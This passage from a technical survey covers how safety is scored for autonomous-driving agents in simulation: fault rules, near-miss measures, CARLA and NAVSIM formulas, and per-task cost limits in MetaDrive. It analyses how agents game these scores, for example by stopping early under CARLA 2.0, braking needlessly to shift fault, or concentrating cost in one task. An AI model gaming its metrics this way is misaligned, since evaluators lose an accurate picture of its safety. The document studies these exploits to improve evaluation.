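| Situation | AlpaSim's rule | ReactSim-Bench's rule, roles swapped | Careful-driver rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ego vehicle drives into a stopped car | At fault | At fault | At fault if braking in time was possible |
| The ego vehicle brakes for nothing and the car behind hits it | Not at fault | Not at fault | At fault, if the model driver takes over before the braking |
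| The ego vehicle pulls out around the van, freezes in the oncoming lane, and an oncoming car hits its front | At fault | Not at fault, because it had stopped | At fault, if the model driver takes over before the ego vehicle pulls out |
| Another car swerves into the side of the moving ego vehicle | At fault | Not at fault | At fault only if braking in time was possible |

Unnecessary braking is the most worrying case for an agent with a cost limit. If the cost covers only at-fault collisions, as AlpaSim defines them, training could produce an agent that brakes hard at every ambiguous shadow. This would reduce front collisions and increase rear ones, so the at-fault count would fall even if the total number of collisions stayed the same. Evaluators should always publish the total next to the at-fault count, and list rear collisions separately with the ego vehicle's deceleration just before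 each one.

The careful-driver rule comes closest to what people usually mean by fault, but its results depend heavily on the driver model. Xiao and colleagues judged the same set of simulated collisions using three models. They attributed 88.7% of the collisions to the agent using their primary model, 79.7% using a Japanese model and 97.1% using Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. In 73.8% of cases, the agent should have avoided the crash under all three models. These shares are high partly because the researchers trained their scenario generator to produce avoidable collisions, so the figures don't represent ordinary tests.

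The primary model also avoids crashes only by braking. On recorded German roundabouts, where vehicles approach along curves and often from the side, the share of crashes it attributed to the agent fell to 57.5%. Some of the remaining crashes may have been avoidable by steering.

### Ending the run at first contact

In the AlpaSim tests by Cho and colleagues, scoring stops at the first collision of any kind, the first road departure, or the 4-metre cutoff mentioned earlier. CARLA's competition lets the agent continue after a collision. According to CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, a route ends early for other reasons, such as the agent straying more than 30 metres from it or staying blocked for 180 simulated seconds.

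Continuing a run after an unsafe event and ending it there both distort the count. If the run continues, one mistake can cause several events, for example when a crash leaves the car in the oncoming lane and leads to a second crash. If the run ends, later events never happen, which can make a bad agent look safer than it is. If an agent leaves the road in 30 of 100 scenes before it meets another vehicle, only the other 70 can still produce a collision. Seven collisions would then be 7% of all scenes but 10% of the scenes in which a collision was possible. An agent that stays on the road better would face more traffic and might collide more often for that reason alone.

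An invented run shows how much these rules matter. The ego vehicle scrapes along a parked car for 20 frames and then stops. Another car hits it from behind, with contact for three frames. The ego vehicle then drives on and clips a pedestrian with its front corner, with contact for two frames.

| Counting rule | Count |
|---|---|
| Frames with contact | 25 |
| Crash records, one for each party | 6 |
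| Collisions, with repeated contact merged | 3 |
| At-fault collisions under AlpaSim's fault rule, if the run continues | 2 |
| At-fault collisions under ReactSim-Bench's rule, with roles swapped and pedestrians included | 2 |
| Collisions, if the run ends at first contact | 1 |
| Failed runs | 1 |

Small changes to the run would make the rules' results differ more. If the pedestrian had walked into the side of the moving car, there would still be two at-fault collisions under AlpaSim's fault rule, but only one under ReactSim-Bench's. If the rear collision had come first, AlpaSim's scoring would have stopped there and recorded no at-fault collision, even though the ego vehicle then hit a pedestrian.

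### Choosing what to divide by

A count of unsafe events means little unless we know how much the agent drove. Suppose an agent completes 100 routes of 150 metres and collides once in six of them. That is 6% of runs, or 0.4 collisions per kilometre. If it averages 10 metres per second, it drives for 25 minutes, which gives 14.4 collisions per hour. An agent that drives the same routes at half the speed and also has six collisions gets 7.2 per hour, so dividing by time makes slower driving look safer. CARLA's competition reports infractions per kilometre.

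For a single scenario, it often makes sense to divide collisions by encounters, such as attempts to pass the van. Suppose the agent with the cost limit waits behind the van in 40 of 100 runs, tries to pass in the other 60 and collides in six. The old agent always tries to pass and also collides in six. Both collide in 6% of runs, but the new agent collides in 10% of its attempts to pass. The evaluator should report both rates and the number of attempts, since an agent can lower its collision rate per run by waiting.

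The wrong denominator can also hide a problem. Wang, Xiang and colleagues calculate collision rates per scene and per moving vehicle, but calculate traffic-light violation rates only per scene. Most vehicles in a scene have no traffic light to obey, so including them all would make violations look rare. The equivalent precaution for the ego vehicle is to divide its red-light violations by the number of red lights it met, rather than by a distance that includes motorway driving.

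Even within one study, two collision rates may have different denominators. In an open-loop test, Cho and colleagues had each agent produce six possible paths per sample and measured the share of paths that touched another road user, regardless of fault. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Super scored 5.5% over five seconds on ordinary driving when it generated continuous paths. The closed-loop figure of 8.4% mentioned earlier is the share of scenes with an at-fault collision, so the difference between the two numbers doesn't measure how much worse the agent drives in closed loop.

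None of these denominators accounts for how often each kind of encounter occurs on real roads, which requires separate weighting.

### Counting near misses

Two good agents may crash too rarely to be compared by collisions alone, so evaluators also use surrogate safety measures, which record how close an agent came to a crash. *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023) traces these measures back to 1967 and describes time to collision as one of the most widely adopted in research on rear-end crashes.

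To calculate time to collision, the evaluator divides the gap between two road users by the speed at which it is closing:

$$\text{TTC} = \frac{d}{\Delta v}.$$

Time to collision is the gap between two vehicles divided by their closing speed, so a gap of 20 metres closing at 8 metres per second gives 2.5 seconds. The measure is undefined when the gap isn't closing, even if both cars are travelling at 100 kilometres per hour with 2 metres between them.

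Details of the calculation can exclude the danger under study. Zhang and colleagues subtract one vehicle's speed from the other's and consider only vehicles that are ahead and point in a similar direction. This works when one car follows another. At the parked van, however, the ego vehicle and an oncoming car approach each other at the sum of their speeds, 5 plus 10 metres per second, so they would close a 30-metre gap in 2 seconds. Subtracting 10 from 5 would give a negative closing speed, and the results would omit the near miss.

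Post-encroachment time measures how narrowly two road users missed each other at a particular place. If the first leaves the shared area at $t_1$ and the second enters it at $t_2$, then

$$\text{PET} = t_2 - t_1.$$

If the ego vehicle clears the oncoming lane at 12.0 seconds and the oncoming car reaches the same spot at 13.2 seconds, the post-encroachment time is 1.2 seconds. Unlike time to collision, this measure needs no assumption about future movement, but it can hide an emergency because hard braking by the oncoming driver makes it longer. In reactive traffic, the evaluator should therefore record how hard other drivers braked as well.

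Foretellix's *Introduction to Safety Metrics* lists several alternatives, including the deceleration needed to avoid a crash. A vehicle 20 metres behind another and closing at 8 metres per second needs a steady deceleration of $8^2 / (2 \times 20) = 1.6$ metres per second squared if the vehicle ahead keeps its speed. That is gentle braking, so the situation looks less alarming than a time to collision of 2.5 seconds might suggest.

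Distance alone is a simpler but cruder measure. One simulated driving challenge deducts points from its safety score whenever the ego vehicle comes within 5 metres of the other road user (*Where does the challenge take place?*). On a normal street, almost any car passing in the next lane comes that close. Cho and colleagues report the smallest distance to an obstacle only as a diagnostic and do not treat any value as better or worse.

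#### Do near misses predict crashes?

ReactSim-Bench reports both collisions and near misses for the same scenes. Zhang and colleagues tested six learned traffic models and plain replay. For each, they counted at-fault collisions with the ego vehicle and near misses, meaning vehicles whose time to collision with it fell below 0.5 seconds. The two counts rank the seven methods in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of about 0.86. Part of this agreement is automatic, because the researchers set time to collision to zero once two vehicles overlap, so many collisions also count as near misses.

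Near-miss rates don't always track collision rates. The traffic model VBD had 19% fewer near misses than MTR, another traffic model (0.47 per scene against 0.58), but 56% more collisions (0.23 against 0.15). Anyone who measured only near misses would have picked the model that crashed more. These are traffic models in deliberately difficult scenes, so the ratios don't carry over to driving agents or real roads, but they show that a fixed conversion from near misses to crashes can fail badly.

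Near misses are still useful for finding where an agent takes risks, but they are weaker evidence that one agent crashes less than another. In a simulator, it is usually better to run more tests until there are enough collisions to compare.

### Recording how severe a collision was

A collision count gives a touch at walking pace the same weight as a head-on crash. Injury risk rises steeply with speed, partly because a car's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed, so a car at 10 metres per second has four times the energy it has at 5. Location also matters, because crossing crashes at a four-way stop generally happen at lower speeds than those in which a driver runs a red light.

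For people inside a car, a useful measure is how much their car's velocity changes in the crash. If the ego vehicle is travelling at 5 metres per second and collides head-on with a car of equal mass travelling at 10, and the two stay together after impact, each car's velocity changes by 7.5 metres per second. If the oncoming vehicle is instead a truck with nine times the mass, the ego vehicle's velocity changes by 13.5 metres per second. For a pedestrian, the car's speed at impact is more informative.

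The evaluator should take speeds from the last frame before contact, because the physics model may already have slowed the vehicles by the first frame of contact. A car braking at 8 metres per second squared loses 0.8 metres per second between frames at ten frames per second, so the sampling rate limits the precision of the impact speed.

These records can show a difference that doesn't appear in the count. The agent with the cost limit might hit as many oncoming cars as the old one, but at 3 metres per second instead of 12, which would be a real safety gain. The word "severity" needs care because Xiao and colleagues use it for how hard the model driver would have had to brake. That describes how difficult a crash was to avoid, not how badly it might injure someone.

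### Unsafe conduct without contact

Suppose an agent does not pass a van while an ambulance waits behind the agent. The collision count is correctly zero, but a patient could die because of the delay. CARLA's competition counts failing to yield to an emergency vehicle as an infraction even without contact, as it does running red lights and stop signs. How heavily to penalize each infraction is a separate decision from whether to count it.

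Such rules can also penalise conduct that isn't dangerous. Wang, Xiang and colleagues record a traffic violation when a vehicle runs a red light or stays stopped at a green one. Counting both makes sense for judging whether simulated traffic behaves like real traffic, but in a safety evaluation it would let an agent run more red lights and still improve its total by hesitating less at green ones.

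AlpaSim's wrong-lane rule has a similar problem at the parked van. As Cho and colleagues describe it, a scene counts as a violation if the ego vehicle's heading differs from its lane's direction by more than 120 degrees. In the oncoming lane the difference is about 180 degrees, so even a safe pass can register as a violation. The evaluator should allow the manoeuvre where the scenario requires it and check how much room the agent left for oncoming traffic.

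### What a report must state

Rules for counting unsafe events change over time, and sometimes they don't run as intended. Waymo's *Sim Agents* leaderboard added traffic-light violations and a new filter for time to collision in its 2025 version. NVIDIA disclosed that the off-road check was off for the nuPlan track in an earlier release of its AlpaSim challenge, so a record with no off-road events on that track was not evidence of good driving. The organisers planned to repeat only the scoring stage, which is possible when the full logs still exist, so evaluators should keep theirs.

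To let a reader interpret or recalculate its counts, a report needs to state:

- how the software detects contact and road departures, and how many times per second
- which objects it leaves out, and what happens to pairs that overlap at the start
- when repeated contact with the same object becomes a new event
- the exact fault rule, with total collisions next to at-fault collisions
- which events end a run, and how much driving the agent completed before the end
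- the denominator of every rate, including the number of encounters and attempts for each scenario
- the formula, threshold and exclusions for every near-miss measure
- the impact speed, contact point and type of road user for each collision
- which violations without contact count, and which exceptions apply
- the version of the scoring software, and where readers can get the logs

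## Turning event counts into a safety score

Suppose one agent completes a route but hits two cars, while another stops 40% of the way along and hits nothing. An evaluator can't rank them from event counts alone, so a scoring formula has to set how much progress makes up for a collision. Benchmark designers choose that amount by judgement, and developers who compete on the benchmark learn to exploit it.

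### CARLA's two formulas

CARLA's driving score is the percentage of the route completed times a penalty factor $P$, averaged over all routes. In version 2.0, CARLA calculates the penalty as

$$P = \prod_j p_j^{\,n_j},$$

where $n_j$ is the number of infractions of type $j$ and $p_j$ is the factor for that type. In version 2.1, CARLA uses a sum instead:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j c_j n_j}.$$

| Infraction | Factor $p$ in 2.0 | Coefficient $c$ in 2.1 | $P$ after one infraction in 2.1 |
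|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Hitting a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Hitting a static object | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Not yielding to an emergency vehicle | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Taking over four minutes in a scenario | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Driving much slower than nearby traffic | 0.70 at worst | 0.40 at worst | 0.71 at worst |
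| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

The first infraction lowers the score by almost the same amount in both versions, but later ones remove a smaller share of the remaining score in 2.1. For vehicle collisions, that share is always 40% in 2.0, while in 2.1 it falls to 29% for the second collision and 11% for the eighth.

An agent can also be penalized several times for one mistake. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (Koran, Sinodinos and colleagues, 2026) points out that many timeouts and blocked agents result directly from an earlier collision. A crash that leaves the car stuck until the scenario times out multiplies the 2.0 score by 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, and the agent may also lose the rest of the route. The same crash lowers the score less if the car bounces free.

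CARLA multiplies each route's completion by its penalty factor and then averages the results, so readers can't recover the driving score by multiplying the two averages. When Koran and colleagues added a collision detector to an existing agent, average completion rose by 6.62% and the average penalty factor improved by 19.23%. Multiplying the averages would suggest a 27% higher driving score, but the actual gain was 14.12%.

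The older product is still common because Bench2Drive uses it, though without the penalty for slow driving. Some researchers include that penalty, which can change the score considerably. Wang and colleagues report that the agent Hydra-NeXt scores 65.89 with the penalty and 73.86 under Bench2Drive's own rules, which also allow more time.

This difference may help explain why the SafeDrive agent's closed-loop result was surprisingly poor for its NAVSIM score. *SafeDrive* (2026) lists a factor of 0.7 for driving too slowly in its Bench2Drive formula. If the developers applied that factor, the agent's driving score is not comparable with the scores of agents that didn't face the penalty, and cautious driving becomes a more plausible reason for its low rank.

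### Why it paid to stop early

Imagine a long route on which an agent hits one vehicle at the end of every eighth of the distance.

| Agent stops after | Vehicle collisions | Score in 2.0 | Score in 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of the route | 2 | 9.0 | 10.4 |
| 50% | 4 | 6.5 | 13.2 |
| 75% | 6 | 3.5 | 14.4 |
| 100% | 8 | 1.7 | 15.2 |

In 2.0, the agent scores five times as much if it gives up after a quarter of the route. Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, worked out the best place to stop. Let $I$ be the agent's typical penalty factor per kilometre, $L$ the route length in kilometres and $x$ the fraction of the route it drives. The expected score is then roughly

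$$S(x) = 100\,x\,I^{xL}.$$

Completion grows in proportion to $x$, while the penalty shrinks exponentially. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best stopping point:

$$x^{*} = -\frac{1}{L \ln I}.$$

For their own agent, TF++, they estimated $I = 0.43$ on routes averaging 10.295 kilometres. Under the formula, the agent would get its highest expected score, 4.2, by stopping after 11.5% of the route, or about 1.2 kilometres. Its expected score for driving the whole route would be about 0.02.

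Stopping early raises the score on routes of this length whenever $I$ is below 0.907. If all infractions are vehicle collisions, this threshold corresponds to about two per route. So the fault affected any agent that averaged more than two such collisions on a ten-kilometre drive, which in 2024 meant practically every learned agent.

The researchers then tested the effect on CARLA's long validation routes. When TF++ drove as far as it could, it completed 68.53% of the distance on average and scored 0.96. When they made it stop after one kilometre, it completed 11.47% and scored 5.10, more than five times as high. The 0.96 score was still well above the predicted 0.02, probably because infractions cluster on some routes and the better routes raise the average.

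They also noted that no good entry completed more than 18.1% of the distance on the 2.0 competition's secret routes, and concluded that all of these entries stopped early, either deliberately or in effect. TF++ did so deliberately, but for the others, low completion is weaker evidence of a strategy, because an agent that gets stuck also completes little of its route.

When CARLA changed the penalty in March 2025, it also gave the "exponential nature" of the old one as the reason. It calls the new penalty linear, but only the sum in the denominator is linear. If infractions occur at a steady rate that adds $k$ to this sum over a full route, the score after completing a fraction $x$ of the route is $100x/(1+kx)$. This rises with $x$ for every $k$, so an agent always scores higher by driving farther.

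That result depends on infractions being evenly spread. Suppose an agent has driven 90% of a route cleanly and recognises a scenario ahead in which it often hits another vehicle. It scores 90 if it stops, 100 if it continues and finishes cleanly, and 59 if it continues and collides. Stopping gives a higher expected score when the chance of a collision exceeds about 24%. The new formula removes the general advantage of stopping early, but an agent can still gain by stopping just before a scenario it often fails.

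Zimmerlin and colleagues proposed a different remedy, multiplying completion by the penalty per kilometre instead of the accumulated penalty. With this formula, and harsher penalty factors to keep the scores in a similar range, stopping after one kilometre lowered TF++'s score from 4.94 to 2.27. *PlanT 2.0* (2025), which presents a privileged agent, reports this normalised score on long routes and the official driving score on short ones.

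The earlier scoring rule in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* also changed how agents drove. It used the same factors for collisions and red lights but had no penalty for slow driving. According to *SimLingo* (2025), which presents a camera-based agent that also processes language, most agents of that period therefore drove very slowly, which made it easier to react to other road users.

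### NAVSIM's score

NAVSIM scores each four-second plan separately and then averages the results. *PlanWAM* (2026), which describes an agent tested on the benchmark, gives the formula for the first version:

$$\text{PDMS} = NC \cdot DAC \cdot \frac{5\,TTC + 5\,EP + 2\,C}{12}.$$

$NC$ stands for no at-fault collision, $DAC$ for staying on the drivable area, $TTC$ for time to collision, $EP$ for progress and $C$ for comfort. Each lies between 0 and 1. *FlowR2A* (2026), a paper on another agent, gives the scoring rules. $NC$ is 0 after an at-fault collision with another road user and 0.5 after one with a static object. $DAC$ is 0 if any corner of the car leaves the drivable area at any moment. If either is 0, the score for that scene is 0, however much progress the agent made.

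Under the fault rule, the ego vehicle is at fault for front collisions, collisions with stopped objects, and side collisions that happen while it is in more than one lane or off the drivable area. An ego vehicle steering around a parked van usually straddles two lanes, so a side collision there would count against it.

But a zero affects only one scene among thousands. An agent that plans to stay still in every scene and meets every other requirement has a progress of 0 but still scores $7/12$, or about 58 out of 100. CARLA would give it 0. On NAVSIM, an agent that makes full progress but causes a collision in 40% of scenes scores 60. NAVSIM scores should therefore be compared with a baseline of 58 rather than 0.

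The weights also favour progress when agents rarely collide. Ten extra points of average progress raise the score by about four points, while one more collision per hundred scenes lowers it by about one point. In Wang and colleagues' comparison of eight agents, progress therefore affected the ranking much more than collisions did.

As with CARLA, averaging the scene scores gives a different result from applying the formula to the average components. For DriveSuprim, one of the eight, the formula gives 91.9 from the averages, but the actual score is 93.5. This happens when failures occur in the same scene, because a scene with both a collision and a road departure loses its score only once.

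*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the second version, which adds traffic lights and driving direction to the multipliers. Touching a red-light zone now reduces a scene's score to zero, whereas running a red light in CARLA reduces the score by about 30%. Because the scorer ignores violations that the human driver also committed, an agent that uses the oncoming lane to pass the van may be penalized if the human waited, but not if the human passed the same way.

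### When the right answer is to stop

All of these formulas assume that the agent should make progress. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) tested agents in situations where that assumption fails. In one set of CARLA scenarios, the gap between two parked cars is set to one of twelve widths, from 3.64 metres down to zero. The ego vehicle is 1.84 metres wide, and the researchers classed any gap below 2.30 metres as blocked, to leave room for mirrors and a safety margin. Four of the twelve widths are below that limit. They ran each agent three times at each width.

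The agents included TF++, SimLingo, PlanT 2.0, TFv6 (the sensor-based agent from Nguyen and colleagues), BridgeDrive (which generates paths with a diffusion model) and HiP-AD (which uses six cameras). The rule-based expert PDM-Lite served as a reference.

On the blocked widths, SimLingo drove into the parked cars every time and averaged a driving score of 52.2. The three agents that always stopped averaged between 37.8 and 40.6. In one comparison with the corridor fully closed and the same traffic settings, TFv6 stopped and scored 39.1, while BridgeDrive pushed past the cars and scored 54.5.

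The driving score gives no credit for the decision to stop, but it doesn't consistently favour forcing a way through either. BridgeDrive also made contact in all twelve blocked runs, yet it averaged 36.1, below every agent that stopped. The number of contacts may explain part of this, since under the product formula an agent that completes the route scores 60 after hitting one vehicle and 36 after hitting two.

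#### Commitment and competence

Bulat and colleagues replace the single score with two curves, commitment and competence. Commitment is the probability that the agent attempts the passage at a given width, and competence is the probability that it gets through without contact. They fit an S-shaped curve to each where the data allow it and report the width at which each probability crosses one half, with an interval that reflects variation between runs.

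For TFv6, commitment crosses one half at 2.82 metres and competence at 2.84. It attempts almost exactly the corridors it can manage, though it refused 8 of its 24 runs at passable widths. BridgeDrive attempts every width, including the closed one, but passes cleanly only at widths of about 2.90 metres or more. In one narrower corridor, it pushed a parked car 55 centimetres aside. The two agents need similar widths to pass safely, but they differ in whether they stop when they can't, and a developer would fix that differently from poor steering.

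The expert enters only corridors at least 3.14 metres wide, so it refuses narrower ones that some learned agents can use. As a result, it had the lowest average driving score of the seven agents across the twelve widths, at 59.2. The low score is partly fair, because the expert refused passable corridors, but it also lost points for stopping where it should have.

In another set of scenarios, a vending machine sticks out into the lane but always leaves enough room to pass. The expert hit the machine in all 36 runs and still averaged 63.5. TF++ passed it cleanly 8 times, refused to pass 25 times and touched it 3 times, for an average of 50.8. Its clean passes show that the scenario was possible, even though the expert failed every time.

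The method also works with moving traffic. The researchers staged left turns across an oncoming lane and measured the gaps the traffic left. They classed waiting as the correct decision when a gap was too short even for a car already rolling. Each agent met 29 such gaps. The expert waited at 13, TFv6 at 6, BridgeDrive at 3 and the other learned agents at none. TF++ never waited at these gaps, although it had stopped at every blocked corridor, so an agent that stops for parked cars may still pull out in front of moving ones. For the parked-van question, this is a good reason to test gaps in oncoming traffic directly.

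#### Decision accuracy

Decision accuracy summarises whether an agent made the right choice and carried it out:

$$DA = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\Pr[\text{clean pass} \mid \text{passable}] + \Pr[\text{stop} \mid \text{blocked}]\big).$$

For oncoming traffic, "passable" means the agent can use the gap, and "blocked" means it should wait. An agent that always stops scores 0.5, and one that never stops scores at most 0.5. The table's last two columns average the parked-car scenarios and two sets of left turns.

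| Agent | Driving score, blocked corridors | Stops in 12 blocked runs | Average driving score | Decision accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 37.8 | 12 | 79.8 | 0.74 |
| TFv6 | 39.1 | 12 | 75.5 | 0.60 |
| PlanT 2.0, first of three versions | 44.0 | 3 | 72.6 | 0.56 |
| TF++ | 40.6 | 12 | 59.5 | 0.49 |
| HiP-AD | 39.2 | 11 | 70.4 | 0.44 |
| SimLingo | 52.2 | 0 | 63.0 | 0.28 |
| BridgeDrive | 36.1 | 0 | 71.8 | 0.26 |

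The two measures agree on the top three agents. However, BridgeDrive has the fourth-highest driving score in this table but the lowest decision accuracy, and TF++ has the lowest driving score but a middling decision accuracy.

These rankings are less certain than the two-decimal scores imply. The 95% interval is 0.67 to 0.81 for the expert and 0.53 to 0.68 for TFv6, so they overlap slightly. CARLA's results also vary between identical runs, and one repeated scenario produced driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. With three runs per variant, the scores often can't distinguish agents ranked next to each other. More runs would help, but testing all seven agents already takes about 220 hours on one graphics processor.

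The labels depend on judgement too. PlanT 2.0 drove through the 2.07-metre corridor without contact in all three runs, although the researchers had classed it as blocked. In separate checks, they counted that width as passable and tried different safety margins for gaps in traffic. The expert and TFv6 still ranked highest, SimLingo and BridgeDrive still ranked lowest, and only the agents in between changed places.

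Decision accuracy also weights events against each other. It counts a needless refusal the same as driving into a blocked corridor, and a scraped mirror the same as a violent crash. The average can also hide a dangerous change. When Bulat and colleagues retrained the navigation software of a simulated warehouse robot, its decision accuracy rose from 0.34 to 0.50. The robot now passed every passable gap cleanly but no longer stopped at any blocked one. In one group of scenarios left out of the retraining, the old version had stopped in all 15 blocked runs, and the new version made contact in all 15.

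### Does version 2.1 fix the problem?

The 2.1 formula prevents most early stopping, but it doesn't give an agent credit for stopping at a blockage, such as one 40% of the way along a route.

| What the agent does | Score in 2.0 | Score in 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at the blockage, no timeout penalty | 40 | 40 |
| Stops at the blockage, with a timeout penalty | 28 | 29 |
| Hits one vehicle and completes the route | 60 | 59 |
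| Hits two vehicles and completes the route | 36 | 42 |
| Hits three vehicles and completes the route | 22 | 32 |
| Hits a pedestrian and completes the route | 50 | 50 |

In both versions, the agent scores more by hitting a vehicle, or even a pedestrian, than by stopping. In the earlier version, an agent that hit two vehicles scored less than one that stopped without a timeout penalty, but in version 2.1 it scores slightly more. Version 2.1 penalizes repeated infractions less, which removes the reward for giving up early but also reduces the penalty for forcing a way through.

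The result also depends on where the blockage is. If it were 70% of the way along the route, an agent that stopped there would score 70, more than the agent that collided. An evaluator could therefore reverse the ranking of the two agents by moving the parked cars further down the road, even though the danger would be the same.

The same problem affects the agent with the cost limit. Suppose the van is 40% of the way along the route. The old agent always tries to pass it, and completes all 100 runs but crashes in 6. The new agent never crashes, but it passes the van in only 60 runs and waits behind it in the other 40. Under version 2.1 scoring, the old agent gets 97.5 and the new one 76, before any timeout penalties. Waiting forever is a failure, so a lower score is defensible. But someone who saw only the two scores would not know that the cost limit had eliminated the crashes.

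### What to report beside the score

Reports should list completion and penalties separately. *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards* (2025) does this to distinguish agents that make too little progress from those that break rules. *AutoAgent0* (2026) also reports collisions per route and the success rate, which is the share of runs without a disqualifying event.

The success rate can distinguish agents that have the same driving score. An agent that completes every route but runs one red light on each has a 2.0 driving score of 70 and a success rate of 0%. An agent that completes 70% of routes perfectly and fails to move on the rest also has a driving score of 70, but its success rate is 70%. However, *PlanT 2.0* notes that the success rate ignores how serious a failure was. It also usually counts a correct stop at a blocked road as a failure.

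*Fail2Drive* (2026), a CARLA benchmark for unfamiliar situations, tests which kinds of change lower an agent's results. According to *BLUE* (2026), a paper on a driving agent, it also combines driving score and success rate into their harmonic mean, which stays low if either one is low. But neither metric credits a correct stop, so their harmonic mean doesn't either. Evaluators should instead include scenarios in which stopping is right, and report the stop rate there alongside the clean-pass rate in passable scenarios.

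Every extra measure also needs checking. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that Bench2Drive's comfort score mostly measures how long a car stands still. The score divides a run into one-second pieces and counts those with smooth motion, so every second a car is stuck counts as comfortable. Errors in units and sampling rate also made nearly all actual driving look rough. Across eight agents, the correlation between comfort and time spent stationary was 0.97, but it fell to 0.06 when the researchers fixed the errors and scored comfort over equal distances.

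Running simple baselines would expose many such faults. An agent that never moves and one that drives at constant speed without sensors both take little compute to run. If either does well on a measure, a good result on that measure is weak evidence of good driving. The report should also name the formula's version and state whether slow driving affects the score.

A single score is still useful. A developer with fifty versions of an agent needs a rule for choosing one. An evaluator who reports ten measures without naming a main one beforehand can usually find one that improved. The designer of a score must also state how much progress offsets a collision, which people otherwise decide without saying so when they read a table of results.

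The main measure for a safety claim should be a collision rate, with a minimum completion rate so that the agent can't succeed by standing still. The evaluator should choose the collision measure and the completion threshold before the first run. The driving score can be a secondary result for comparison with published agents. If there are several driving tasks, the evaluator must also decide whether to average their results, since an average can hide a task in which the agent has become more dangerous.

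## Comparing safety across several driving tasks

Suppose the agent with the cost limit hits fewer oncoming cars at the parked van but collides more often when merging onto a motorway. Whether it is safer overall depends on how the evaluator combines the results from the two tasks. Adding up the collisions is simplest, but the total usually means very little.

One reason is that runs differ in length. Suppose the agent collides in 4 of 100 runs at the van, each 150 metres long, and in 4 of 100 motorway runs, each 10 kilometres long. That makes 8 collisions in 200 runs. But the agent has 4 collisions in 15 kilometres at the van and 4 in 1,000 kilometres on the motorway, so its collision rate per kilometre is about 67 times higher at the van.

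Costs are even harder to add because researchers define them differently, sometimes within one simulator. In MetaDrive, *SafeDreamer* (2023) assigns a cost of 1 when the car collides or leaves the road, and reports an average cost of 2.2 per run. Guan and colleagues used MetaDrive tasks that also assign a cost for speeding, and their agent averages about 23, so comparing the two averages doesn't show which agent drives more safely.

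Another problem with training one agent on several tasks is that the agent can drive more dangerously in one task to collect more reward overall. Whether training discourages this depends on how the designer defines the cost limit.

### Limiting the average or limiting every task

Let $J_R^k(\pi)$ and $J_C^k(\pi)$ be the average total reward and cost per run when policy $\pi$ drives task $k$, and let there be $K$ tasks. A limit on average cost gives the problem

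$$\max_{\pi}\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} J_R^k(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} J_C^k(\pi) \le \bar{c}.$$

With a limit of 25 on the average cost over nine tasks, the agent could have a cost of 225 in one task and none in the other eight. Distributing cost unevenly can also increase the total reward. Suppose an extra unit of cost adds 10 points of reward on an empty curved road but only 2 at a roundabout. Moving one unit of cost from the roundabout to the curved road then adds 8 points and leaves the average cost unchanged.

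Guan and colleagues keep this objective but use the separate limits mentioned earlier:

$$J_C^k(\pi) \le \bar{c}_k \quad \text{for every task } k.$$

The reward is still averaged across tasks, so an agent could meet all nine limits by not driving in the hardest task and lose only that task's share of the reward. The minimum completion rate should therefore apply to each task separately.

### The nine MetaDrive tasks

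Guan and colleagues combined three road layouts with three traffic densities. The easy layout has curves, the medium one has T-junctions and crossroads, and the hard one has T-junctions, roundabouts and ramps. Traffic is sparse, medium (labelled "mean") or dense. The tasks come from DSRL, a collection of recorded runs that Liu, Guo and colleagues presented in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Researchers still use these tasks, for example in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026).

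The training is offline, so an agent learns only from the recorded runs and doesn't drive until the test. Guan and colleagues trained each method three times with different random seeds, kept the best model from each training run, and tested it 10 times per task, so each result below summarises 30 test runs. Keeping the best model can make results look better than they would in a new test, especially if the selection relied on similar runs.

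The cost limit is 25 in every task. This is a conventional value, and *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) uses it for simulated robots that run, avoid hazards or circle near a boundary. The limit is stricter on some layouts than on others. The highest cost in the recorded runs is 85 on the easy and hard layouts, so the limit is 29% of the maximum there, compared with 50% on the medium layout, where the highest cost is 50.

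According to Liu, Guo and colleagues, cost in these tasks comes from collisions, leaving the road and speeding. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the same three. But *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions only collisions and leaving the road, so someone who read only that paper could easily mistake the cost for a measure of crashes.

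A cost of 25 can also come from fewer than 25 events. In its MetaDrive tests, *Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection* (2022) adds 1 to the cost at every time step of contact and lets the run continue, so one long scrape could use up the whole limit. The same could happen in DSRL, whose runs last up to 1,000 steps, if its cost accumulates in the same way.

#### The averages and what they hide

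Guan and colleagues proposed CDCP, a method that generates actions to match a requested reward and cost. They compared it with five existing methods that they adapted to several tasks.

| Method | Mean reward | Mean cost | Cost in worst task | Tasks above 25 | Cost per 100 reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTCPQ | −3.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0 | Not meaningful |
| CMTDD | 63.5 | 21.5 | 24.1 | 0 | 33.9 |
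| MTCDT | 108.3 | 22.2 | 37.0 | 3 | 20.5 |
| CDCP | 270.5 | 23.1 | 25.2 | 1 | 8.5 |
| CMTDiff | 246.6 | 30.3 | 45.5 | 5 | 12.3 |
| MTCOptiDICE | 178.3 | 39.8 | 57.4 | 8 | 22.3 |

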